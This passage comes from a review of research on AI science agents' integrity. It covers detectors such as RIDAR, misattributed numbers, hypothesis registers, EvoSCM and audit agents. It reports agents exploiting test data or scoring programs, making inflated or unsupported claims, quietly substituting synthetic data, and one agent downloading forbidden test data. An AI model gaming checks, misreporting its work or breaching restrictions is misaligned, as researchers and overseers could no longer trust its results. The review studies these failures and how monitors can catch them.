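The second case concerns a faster way for language models to generate text. The agent showed that its method did about half as much processing per generated token as one rival. It had no comparable measurement for another rival, and at one point it deleted a number after recognising that it had not measured it. But in its conclusion it still called the method "the most cache-efficient among parallel decoders", a claim it had supported only against the first rival.

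Both misstatements matter to anyone who builds on the work, but neither presents a failed project as a successful one. Because the two cases were selected as illustrations, they can't show what is typical. Experts could find out by taking a random sample of the findings and judging how many would change a paper's main conclusion.

Some findings also depend on how Siow and colleagues set up the tasks. They left the answers to the data-science tests in a folder that agents could open but were told not to use for developing methods. They also set a 24-hour limit without enforcing it in software, so that any breach would be visible. RIDAR found that agents exploited the test data or the scoring program in 88% of the data-science runs. But these tasks supply a scoring program and ask the agent to improve its score, and the definition of test-case exploitation includes repeatedly adapting to test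 scores. Some of the 88% may therefore be runs in which agents used the scoring program as the task suggested.

### What the detector's errors do to the count

If RIDAR is as accurate on the 300 new traces as on the 60 annotated ones, about 87.1% of its 3,964 findings, or roughly 3,450, would be genuine and the other 510 would be false alarms. At a recall of 83.3%, the new traces would contain about 4,150 violations (3,450 / 0.833), of which RIDAR would have missed about 700. The false alarms would largely offset the misses, so 3,964 would be close to the estimated total.

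False alarms would lower the 99.7% by much only if they were concentrated in a few traces. The mathematics problems had the fewest findings, averaging six per trace. If each finding independently has a 12.9% chance of being false, the chance that all six are false is about five in a million. The errors may not be independent, because a detector that misapplies one task's rules could raise the same false alarm repeatedly. A trace with only one finding also has a 12.9% chance of being clean.

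A larger problem is that the 99.7% figure is not very informative. When traces contain 13 violations on average, nearly all of them will contain at least one, and longer projects have more opportunities for violations. Human work would also do badly by this standard. *Beyond fabrication* cites a check of about 250,000 statistical results in psychology, which found at least one inconsistency in roughly half of the papers. The two percentages aren't comparable, because RIDAR applies many more tests and covers the whole research process, but both show how easily work can be classed as faulty when a single fault is enough.

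The number of violations found also depends on the detector. When Siow and colleagues replaced the verifying model with the smaller GPT-5.6 Luna, precision rose to 96.0% but recall fell to 54.4%. If the same 300 traces do contain 4,150 violations, that version would have reported about 2,350. A count like 3,964 is therefore useful mainly for comparing agents under the same detector.

The assumption that the detector is equally accurate for all agents is uncertain, because the annotated traces of complete research projects all came from one agent, Claude Code with GLM-5.2. None of the 300 traces came from GPT-6 Astra or any of the Claude Opus models.

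### Numbers from the wrong experiment

A false number in a paper may be fabricated, meaning that no experiment produced it, or it may be a real result that the agent assigned to the wrong experiment. A search for fabricated numbers will not catch the second kind of error.

*Beyond fabrication* examines this in papers from *Into the Unknown* (Kim and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark in which nine agents each wrote follow-ups to 15 recent papers in the physical and computational sciences. GPT-6 Astra judged the integrity of all 135 submissions and passed 21. It mostly faulted papers for not matching the work the agents had done. The method in the paper did not match the code in 52% of the checks on that point, and reported numbers did not match the records in 38%. One paper claimed 400 rounds of training when the logs show 320, and another claimed ten repetitions when the agent had run nine.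 The judge found selective reporting in 5% of the relevant checks and hard-coded results in 1%.

Two of the researchers then labelled 256 individual numbers from 18 submissions by hand, of which 211 were actual results. For 158 of these results, the files contained the same value for the quantity that the paper described. For 47, the "wrong source" group, the value appeared only in connection with something else, such as a different experiment, model or statistic. The remaining six did not appear in the files at all. After correction for how the sample was drawn, the "wrong source" group made up about 81% of the unsupported numbers.

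Some of the matches strongly suggest a mix-up. One paper gave a fidelity of 0.9992 for its proposed method, but the files record that fidelity for the baseline. Another presented the result of a single run as the average of three. Such errors could be unintentional, though crediting the new method with the baseline's score would also benefit the paper.

The overall split between invented and misplaced numbers is less reliable, because an agent's files can contain so many numbers that an invented one will often match something by accident. In the study's control, which changed the last digits of reported numbers to make them wrong, 88% of the altered values still matched an entry somewhere in the files, or 72% without entries from bulk data. So even if agents had invented every unsupported number, most would probably have ended up in the "wrong source" group.

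For example, one paper reported that a method multiplied the number of certain quantum operations by 1.57, but the only match in the files was a step that took 1.57 seconds. The agent may have copied the wrong line, but a coincidence seems at least as likely, in which case the number's source is unknown. Altered values stay close to real results, where the files may contain especially many numbers, so an invented number might match less often than an altered one. Still, the 81% can't be read as the share of unsupported numbers that come from real experiments.

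The reverse mistake is to assume that a number missing from the files was invented. The agent may have taken it from earlier literature, or calculated it while writing and never saved it. The researchers do not call any of the six missing numbers fabricated.

MLR-Bench (Chen and colleagues, 2025), an earlier benchmark of open-ended machine-learning research, found fabricated or invalidated results in about 80% of the cases it inspected, according to *Beyond fabrication*. That figure combines fabricated results with those of flawed experiments, so it can't show how common fabrication is.

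### Tracing a number to its source

A useful check has to establish where a number came from, not just that it exists. The researchers behind *Beyond fabrication* wrote a program that does this without a language model. For each number in the paper, it finds every entry in the result files that rounds to the same value. It then compares the words around the number in the paper, C, with the words around the entry in the file, E, by calculating

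score = |C ∩ E| / √(|C ∪ E| × |C|).

The vertical bars denote a word count, so the score is high when the two contexts share most of their words. The program certifies a number if that number's best score is at least 0.12 and higher than the best scores of ten slightly altered values.

One paper reports the value 0.8749 in a sentence that mentions "half-chain entropy". The files contain 0.87487 under the name "half_chain_entropy_bits". This match scores 0.38, and the program certifies the number. Another paper reports a result of 0.1000, which occurs 24 times in the files. The best match is a configuration setting with a score of 0.11, so the program doesn't certify the number. The human annotators also concluded that it came from the wrong source.

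The annotators confirmed 78 (92%) of 85 numbers that the program certified. Claude Opus 5.5, which received the same evidence as the annotators, recognised far more of the correct numbers but also accepted 19 of the 47 with the wrong source. But the program certifies only about a third of the numbers that have a proper source. Most of the numbers it leaves uncertified are correct, so a failure to certify isn't evidence of a false claim.

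The program certified an average of 76% of the numbers in papers by GPT-6 Astra and 63% in those by GPT-5.6 Sol, but 8% to 17% for the other seven agents. Eleven of GPT-6 Astra's 15 papers also passed the integrity judgement, while six of the nine agents had no paper pass. GPT-6 Astra was the official judge, so it may have favoured its own papers. But Claude Opus 5.5, as a second judge on 30 of the papers, also found the fewest faults in those by OpenAI's models. It was more lenient overall and passed 12 of the 30, twice as many as GPT-6 Astra did. The pass rate therefore depends a good deal on the judge, but OpenAI's agents did better than the others with both judges and in the program's results.

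Papers from longer runs had lower integrity scores, but this was because some agents both ran longer and reported less accurately. Once the researchers accounted for the agent and the task, the length of the run made no clear difference to the scores.

### Evidence of intent

Tests that make honest success impossible bear more directly on deception, because an agent can finish the task only by departing from the instructions or the evidence. SciIntegrity-Bench (Yang, Liu and Xu, 2026) puts agents in this situation, and Liu and colleagues report that 34.2% of its 231 runs ended in failure or a flawed output. Siow and colleagues add that models facing infeasible tasks generated synthetic substitutes, sometimes without disclosing that they had done so.

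An undisclosed substitute is more suspicious than a misread table because the agent has to create it, but the agent may have treated it as a placeholder and failed to label it in the final report. Trehan and Chopra saw coding agents lose track of earlier decisions as their sessions grew longer, and saw the writing agent rely on recent files without consulting the original plans. An agent can therefore record a limitation early in a project and omit it later without intending to conceal it.

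The text-generation case is one of the few here where the trace shows what the agent had recognised. It knew that it had no measurement for one rival, yet it claimed to beat all of them. But it had also deleted the unmeasured number, which an agent trying to deceive readers would have had reason to keep. One way to tell a lapse from deception would be to rerun the last step many times, with and without the agent's earlier admission placed directly before the instruction to write the conclusion. If the false claim disappeared when the admission was in view, the agent had probably lost track of it, but if the claim persisted, forgetting could not explain it.

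## Proposed causes and the remedies built on them

Researchers have proposed several causes for the way agents treat contrary results, and each suggests a different remedy. A better record of the investigation should help if an agent makes a false claim because it has lost track of something it wrote earlier, but may change little if training has taught the agent to favour positive results. Researchers have tested the remedies more often than the causes.

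| Proposed cause | Remedy | Has anyone tested the cause? |
|---|---|---|
| Agents optimise a single score | Training in scientific simulators, with goals that can change | No, researchers have only argued for it |
| Published research leaves out failures and null results | Registering failed attempts and training on them | In part: models propose few null hypotheses, but the link to their training text is an inference |
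| Agents keep no explicit record of their beliefs | A register of hypotheses, or a set of causal models | Yes, by adding a record |
| Agents have no reason to look for surprises | Systems that search for anomalies or for changes of belief | Not directly |
| Agents judge their own work | Adversarial tests, auditors and monitors | Yes, by adding outside reviewers, mainly for errors in reports |

### Optimising a single score

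Bisht and colleagues argue that an agent with one fixed number to optimise is likely to discard anomalies. Researchers pursue several goals at once and change their priorities as results come in, which a single reward can't easily express. Their example is a battery electrolyte that performs far worse in the laboratory than in simulation. If the reward is agreement between simulation and experiment, the agent can raise it by dropping that material. For instance, if the simulation is off by 5% for two materials and by 90% for a third, dropping the third cuts the average error from 33% to 5% without improving the simulation. A researcher would instead look for something the simulation leaves out, such as resistance at the boundaries between crystal grains.

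The argument is plausible but untested. Testing it would require training two agents that differ only in their reward, then giving both the same anomaly. Agents may also declare success because training rewards them for finishing tasks. The studies that found agents declaring false successes didn't vary the training either, so they can't confirm this.

The nearest evidence concerns scores that agents see during a task. In the tasks from Siow and colleagues that supplied a scoring program, agents exploited that program or the test data in 48.3% of runs. Runs on these tasks still had only six or seven violations each, compared with an average of 17.6 for the open-ended research projects. But the open-ended projects also required more writing, so the lower totals aren't evidence that a score makes agents more honest. A score can also help an agent notice a fault, as it did for the coding agents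 that tracked points on fruit flies.

Bisht and colleagues recommend training agents in scientific simulators, which can generate many varied tasks and let an agent fail using few resources. But this training would teach agents to pursue anomalies only if the designers rewarded them for doing so.

### Training text without failures

Bisht and colleagues also blame the text that models are trained on. Journals publish few failed experiments, and even successful papers rarely describe the anomalies and abandoned ideas that led to them. They cite an experiment by Ding and Li (2025) in which language models extended known results but consistently failed to detect anomalies that should have made them abandon a hypothesis. The experiment shows that the problem exists, but not that the training text causes it.

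The largest relevant dataset comes from *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2026). The researchers invited the scientists behind 121,640 recent preprints in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science to judge ideas that models had derived from their own papers. A model first extracted each paper's puzzle, background and hypotheses. The researchers discarded material that gave the hypotheses away, then asked 26 models to propose hypotheses from the puzzle and background alone. They received 25,139 sets of ratings from 6,749 scientists.

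A separate classifier identified null hypotheses, which claim no effect, relationship or difference. The human authors seldom proposed them, and every model proposed them even less often, including two "deep research" systems that could search the web. Bao and colleagues think the most likely reason is that scientists publish positive findings more readily than null ones, which leaves models with few examples to learn from. Testing this would require training a model on text that contains more null results.

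The finding also bears only indirectly on how agents handle anomalies. The models had no contrary data to consider, and a model that rarely predicts "no effect" might still accept that result when the data show it. A null hypothesis doesn't necessarily contradict earlier work, either. But an agent that leaves "no effect" off its list of hypotheses can only choose among the positive explanations.

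Bisht and colleagues propose preserving failures in a public repository where AI scientists must register every hypothesis before testing it. An agent could do this with a single automated request, so registration would take it less effort than it takes people. The repository would expose selective reporting and give future models failed attempts to learn from. There is some evidence that such records are useful. Raccuglia and colleagues (2016) trained a machine-learning model on unpublished failed syntheses, and it was better than experienced chemists at choosing conditions for making new compounds. However, the model was a specialised predictor and did not have to decide whether to give up a hypothesis.

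Training on scientists' preferences may not help. Bao and colleagues trained a model on the ratings they had collected, and it predicted scientists' judgements better than existing automated judges did. But the scientists were more willing to adopt ideas that resembled their own, and gave more weight to an idea's probability of being true than to its novelty. An agent rewarded for pleasing them might therefore become more cautious about contradicting accepted views.

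Preference training may already have had this effect. Bisht and colleagues argue that it pushes models towards the consensus of the people who rate their answers. They asked 12 models from four providers for new hypotheses based on about 100 papers. For the materials papers, taking ten hypotheses from ten different models instead of from one raised the effective number of distinct ideas only from 2.9 to 3.6. Because they compared finished models, they can't tell whether preference training or shared reading made the ideas so similar. Either way, asking a second model for an alternative explanation may add less variety than expected.

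### A register of hypotheses

An agent may also fail to revise a belief because nothing in its scaffold records what it believes. The Hypothesis Evolution Protocol, which *Toward Auditable AI Scientists* introduced in July 2026, adds a register of hypotheses and rules for changing it:

1. The agent proposes a hypothesis, names an observation that would test it, and states the probability that it is true, with a reason.
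2. It runs a test with its usual tools.
3. It attaches the result to the hypothesis as supporting, refuting or inconclusive, and states a new probability. If the result comes from a computation or an analysis, the agent must certify that the set-up was adequate and the result valid. Without this certificate the register stores the result but leaves the probability unchanged.
4. It may refine a hypothesis or merge several into one, but only if it has already attached evidence to them or reached a verdict.
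5. It closes the hypothesis. The software accepts "supported" only at a probability of 0.8 or more and "refuted" only at 0.2 or less. The agent can shelve a hypothesis it can't test further, but must give a reason.

The register keeps every step, so a reader can see when and why a belief changed. In one case the agent proposed a hypothesis with a probability of 0.35, then refuted it after a piece of evidence lowered the probability to 0.16. By Bayes' rule, that change is justified if the evidence was about 2.8 times as likely if the hypothesis was false as if it was true. The protocol doesn't require the agent to give this ratio. The agent states the new probability, and the software checks only whether the change is allowed.

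The certificate also lets the agent explain away an anomaly. If the agent declines to certify an unwelcome result, its belief doesn't change, but the result remains in the register, where an auditor can find it.

The protocol's developers tested it on three questions about crystals. For each family of compounds, an agent running on GPT-5.5 had to find out which structures a fixed computer model of atomic forces favours, and explain the pattern. It generated 10 to 20 hypotheses per question and reached a verdict on all of them. "Supported" was the most common verdict for every question, but the agent's confidence rose for some hypotheses and fell for others. A textbook-style electronic explanation fell from 0.50 to 0.14 and was refuted, and a refined version of it fell from 0.58 to 0.18. Another hypothesis rose from 0.45 to 0.83.

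Every hypothesis that started with a probability above 0.7 ended as supported. *Toward Auditable AI Scientists* suggests that either the agent gave high probabilities only to hypotheses that deserved them, or it didn't test its favourites severely enough. The rule for merging hypotheses adds to the concern about weak testing. Merged hypotheses started at 0.81 on average, already above the threshold for support. Yet a merged hypothesis that includes all its parents' claims can't be more probable than its least probable parent, and the software doesn't check for this.

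In a comparison with three runs per condition, an agent that could plan but had no register spent 83% of its research steps on tests and none on updating beliefs. With the register, the agent usually updated a belief straight after recording evidence. Part of this difference comes from how updates were counted. Any change to a probability in the register counted automatically, whereas GPT-5.5 had to recognise the planning agent's updates in ordinary text. The comparison shows that an agent will use a register if it has one, but it didn't measure whether the agent's conclusions were more often correct.

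### Causal models that make predictions

*EvoSCM* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured correctness. The system stores each hypothesis as a structural causal model, which consists of variables (some possibly hidden), arrows showing which variables affect which, and equations for those effects. Unlike a sentence in a notebook, the model yields a definite prediction for any experiment.

The agent keeps several rival models. In each round it chooses the experiment on which they disagree most and records each model's prediction before running it. When a prediction fails, the agent writes a short rule describing the pattern that the model missed, then makes the smallest change to the model that accounts for it. It can adjust a number, replace an equation, or add or remove an arrow or a hidden variable. It discards the revised model if it contradicts any earlier experiment, which stops the agent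 from accommodating the latest anomaly at the expense of older results.

In one simulated world, the agent began with a force inversely proportional to distance. This law predicted too strong a force at intermediate distances, so by round 30 the agent had added a factor that weakens the force as distance grows. Errors remained at short range. By round 59 the agent had matched the world's true law by replacing the distance r with √(r² + ε²), where ε is a small constant, which kept the force finite as r approached zero.

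Zhao and colleagues tested EvoSCM on DiscoverPhysics, Wiemann and colleagues' benchmark of altered physical worlds. With GPT-5.5 as the base model, EvoSCM passed 56% of single attempts, compared with 7% for an ordinary agent, and needed fewer experiments. The 7% baseline looks low, since Wiemann and colleagues reported 22% for the same model, but the gain is large against either figure. On a test in which agents reconstruct networks of interacting genes, GPT-5.6 Luna recovered 77% of the networks exactly with EvoSCM, up from 19% without it.

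They then removed parts of the system to see which ones mattered. These are the results for GPT-5.5 on DiscoverPhysics:

| Version | Explanation score (%) | Normalised prediction error |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 52 | 0.028 |
| Full EvoSCM, six rival models | 75 | 0.0003 |
| Hypotheses written as free text | 48 | 0.078 |
| Experiments chosen at random | 47 | 0.105 |
| Causal models rewritten without the revision rules | 71 | 0.0005 |
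| One causal model instead of six | 63 | 0.007 |

The version that wrote its hypotheses down in words did no better than the ordinary agent. The agent did nearly as well when it rewrote its models freely, so the rules for revision don't account for most of the gain. Performance fell most when the agent gave up executable models or well-chosen experiments. These results suggest that a record of beliefs helps mainly when the agent can use it to make predictions and decide what to measure next. They don't directly count against the Hypothesis Evolution Protocol, whose register imposes rules that the free-text version lacked.

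Zhao and colleagues also gave causal models built by stronger systems to a smaller model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. It passed no worlds on its own, 15% of single attempts with a causal model it had built itself, and 40% with one from GPT-5.6 Sol. The 40% is weak evidence of how the smaller model reasons, because that causal model already contained a proposed law.

All these tests took place in simulations. EvoSCM also chooses experiments on which its hypotheses disagree. The same rule led Cang's agents to miss a narrow peak that none of their equations predicted.

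### Looking for anomalies in a laboratory

Researchers can also give an agent the explicit job of finding odd results. In *Agentic LLM Reasoning in a Self-Driving Laboratory*, Fei, Rendy and colleagues (2026) gave this job to one agent in a robotic laboratory that makes air-sensitive battery materials. The agent, which ran on GPT-5, searched the accumulated data for samples with an unexpected crystal phase, or with a conductivity far from that of chemically similar samples. A second call to the model then proposed a cause and an experiment to test it. Another agent looked for general patterns. The laboratory made 352 samples over 53 days, and the agents designed 263 of them.

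One of the follow-ups is a good example of how to treat an anomaly. A lithium iron chloride with some indium and less lithium than usual conducted ions more than twice as well as the plain version (0.027 against 0.011 millisiemens per centimetre). The agent asked whether the missing lithium was responsible or whether an undetected indium compound was carrying the ions. It designed a sample with the same shortage of lithium but no indium. The conductivity was even higher, at 0.043, so indium was not necessary for the increase. The pattern-finding agent applied the same idea to a manganese compound and raised its conductivity about thirtyfold.

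In another case, the campaign's goal shaped the follow-up. A promising material kept forming a second phase alongside the intended spinel structure, and the agents suspected that this impurity was responsible for some of the conductivity. But they had been told to prioritise spinels, so they used several experiments to try to eliminate the impurity. They never removed it completely while keeping the conductivity high, and Fei and colleagues concluded that the impurity was probably the good conductor. The impurity phases were already known to conduct well, so the agents didn't miss a discovery. With an unknown phase, the same instruction could have led them to treat a discovery as contamination, much as Bisht and colleagues fear.

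The agents often attributed differences in conductivity to how the metal ions were ordered. These explanations remained untested because the laboratory's instruments couldn't measure that ordering.

Fei and colleagues measured how unexpected each new result was with Shannon surprise, −log p, where p is the probability density that a statistical model fitted to all the earlier samples assigned to the result. Experiments proposed by the anomaly-seeking agent averaged 1.83, compared with 1.61 for the pattern-finding agent and 1.01 for a version of the pattern-finding agent guided by an optimisation program. Fei and colleagues point out that the anomaly-seeking agent may have scored highest because it worked where small changes in temperature or composition have large effects. The share of samples that were both pure and conductive rose from 1.33% of the first 75 that the agents proposed to 5.33%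 of the last 75, but that is a rise from one sample to four. No campaign left out the anomaly-seeking agent, so its contribution is unknown.

SciLink, which Yao, Samantray and colleagues (2025) describe in *Operationalizing Serendipity*, is meant to catch anomalies that would otherwise go unnoticed. It turns everything it detects in microscope images or spectra, including features unrelated to the experiment's purpose, into short claims. One agent searches the literature for earlier reports of each claim, and another scores the claim from 1 (well established) to 5 (groundbreaking). High scores can lead to simulations or further measurements. Yao and colleagues present their examples as demonstrations, not discoveries. A high score can't distinguish a discovery from an artefact, because an artefact peculiar to one microscope may well be absent from the literature.

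### Surprise as a change of belief

AutoDiscovery, a system from the Allen Institute for AI, uses surprise to decide what to investigate. Agarwal, Majumder and colleagues (2025), in *AutoDiscovery*, base it on Bayesian surprise, which measures how far a result moves the model's beliefs. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the beliefs after the result and the beliefs before it:

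surprise = Σ P(h | result) × log₂ [ P(h | result) / P(h) ],

where the sum runs over the possible hypotheses h. Suppose a model gives a hypothesis a probability of 0.9 and its negation 0.1. If a result reverses these figures, the surprise is 0.1 × log₂(0.1/0.9) + 0.9 × log₂(0.9/0.1) = 2.54 bits.

| Belief before | Belief after | Surprise (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.02 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
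| 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.74 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 2.54 |

In the second row, either the result was uninformative, or it contradicted the hypothesis and the model dismissed it as a bug. Bayesian surprise is zero in both cases, so a search guided by it will pass over the anomalies that the model explains away. Shannon surprise avoids this problem because it depends on how improbable the result was, not on how the model reacted. But it is also high for random noise that no one can learn from.

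Agarwal and colleagues tested AutoDiscovery on 21 real datasets from fields such as biology, economics and finance. With the same budget, it produced 5% to 29% more discoveries that surprised the language model than competing methods. AutoDiscovery searches for such results, so this shows that the search works but not that the results matter. In a more useful test, two-thirds of the discoveries also surprised human experts.

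Even a result that surprises experts isn't necessarily important. It may be wrong, like The AI Scientist's impossible cross-validation result, which would have surprised any expert, or it may be real but trivial. A careful confirmation of a doubtful theory, meanwhile, can be important without being very surprising. Surprise is a reason to check a result, but the result's importance depends on whether it holds up and what else it would change.

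Models are also poor judges of what scientists find new. Bao and colleagues asked a model with web search which of two ideas a scientist had rated as more novel. It was right 43% of the time, partly because it gave most ideas nearly the same score. They tested proposed hypotheses, so the figure may not apply to SciLink's judgements of observations, but it's a reason to check those judgements against experts.

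### Challenge from outside

In *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments*, Fa and Culjak (2026) warn that agents make it easy to produce plausible analyses and pick the ones that support a publishable claim, while the analyses that would have refuted it are never run or never published. They propose that when an agent helps produce a claim without a new experiment, it should mainly search for ways the claim could fail. Eulig's regime-shift check, which tests an explanation under conditions its author didn't use, is one way to do this.

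Telling an agent to try to disprove its own claim may not be enough, since Gorman's participants dismissed contrary answers despite a similar instruction. An outside reviewer has less reason to defend the claim, but can help only if they can see what happened.

In *DiscoveryAgent*, Queen, Ciucă and colleagues (2026) measured how much that access matters. Their system saves every query, piece of code and result as a checkpoint, and separate audit agents can search these records, rerun an analysis or return to an earlier state. To test the auditors, they altered 25 of 50 claims from a project on variable stars to make the results look better. An auditor running on GPT-5.6 Sol reached an F1 score of 0.965 with the full records and 0.268 with only the report. Flagging all 50 claims would have scored 0.67, so without the records the auditor must have missed most of the altered claims.

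Records also have to be easy to search. In a project by another system, Kosmos, the altered report gave the coverage of one type of observation as 58.7% instead of the correct 44.3%. Three of six auditors missed the error because the summary they read only referred them to the file with the correct number.

Queen and colleagues then gave eight people an hour to find planted errors in a paper by DiscoveryAgent. The four who had an audit agent found an average of 3.5 errors each, while the four who had only the paper and code found 0.25. The group without the agent found just one error in total, so the fourteenfold difference is very imprecise. The group with the agent reported 33 problems, 19 of which matched none of the planted errors.

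An audit agent also traced some stored predictions to test data that the research agent had downloaded against its instructions, and identified the round in which this happened. The researchers restored the checkpoint from before the download, tightened the restrictions and reran the work from there.

These auditors compare claims with records, so they can catch an inflated number or a forbidden download more easily than a wrong explanation of accurate numbers. Queen and colleagues say their planted-error test doesn't measure whether the science is correct.

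Siow and colleagues built a version of RIDAR that intervenes during the research. A monitoring agent reads the trace as it grows and messages the research agent when it finds a violation. When the research agent tries to finish, the software keeps the session open so the monitor can review the remaining steps and request corrections. Across 60 pairs of runs, with the same task and agent in each pair, the average number of violations at completion was 14.9 without the monitor and 9.4 with it.

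Invented citations, citations that don't support the claim, and descriptions that contradict the records account for 198 of the 328 violations that disappeared. An agent can correct all of these by editing its text, so the overall reduction is weak evidence about whether feedback makes agents run an experiment they had avoided. The monitor and the detector that counted violations afterwards also used the same base model to propose violations, so an agent could have learned to satisfy that model's standards.

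Still, agents seldom ignored the feedback, and they could often correct a fault once the monitor pointed it out. In eight pairs the monitored run ended with more violations than the unmonitored one, and Siow and colleagues examined the 67 violations left in those runs. The monitor had missed 85% of them. In another 10% the monitor ran out of time before its message arrived, and in fewer than 5% the agent received the message but didn't fully repair the fault.

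### Whether scaffolds can help

EvoSCM, the register of hypotheses and RIDAR's monitor all leave the base model unchanged. Their gains can be consistent with the finding of Ríos-García and colleagues that the scaffold accounts for 1.5% of the explained variance in agents' success, because that share depends on which scaffolds researchers compare. For example, if agents solve 50% of tasks with one scaffold and 52% with another, the choice of scaffold hardly matters until researchers add a third that lets agents solve 80%. Ríos-García and colleagues compared only two simple scaffolds, without the features that these remedies add.

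Bisht and colleagues also object that a critic can only choose among ideas the base model has produced. This is a good argument against scaffolds that only reread and rank the model's output. It is weaker when a scaffold leads the agent to new data. EvoSCM lost its whole advantage when it chose experiments at random, which means much of its benefit depended on what it measured.

The base model still limits what a scaffold can do, and a scaffold that helps a strong model can be almost useless to a weak one. On one task, the Hypothesis Evolution Protocol produced an average of 14.7 hypotheses per run with GPT-5.5, but 6.7 with GPT-5.4-mini and 4.0 with GPT-4.1, both weaker models. GPT-5.4-mini left 36% of its hypotheses open. In one run, GPT-4.1 proposed three hypotheses and ran computations but never attached a result to any of them.

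The studies also measure different things. Ríos-García and colleagues counted solved tasks, *Toward Auditable AI Scientists* counted recorded changes of belief, and Siow and colleagues counted violations. An agent could improve on either of the last two measures without solving more tasks. Extra computation may also explain some of the gains. Zhao and colleagues gave all their methods the same experimental budget, but maintaining six causal models probably takes more calls to the base model than maintaining none.

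To separate these explanations, researchers could run several base models on the same tasks, with the same amount of computing, using a simple scaffold, a register of hypotheses, EvoSCM or an outside auditor. They would plant anomalies with known causes, some artefacts and some real effects, and record whether the agent checked the cause and ended with the right hypothesis. If the elaborate scaffolds helped every model, the 1.5% would reflect the earlier study's narrow choice of scaffolds. If they helped only the strongest models, both the scaffold and the base model would matter, and neither could make up for the lack of the other.
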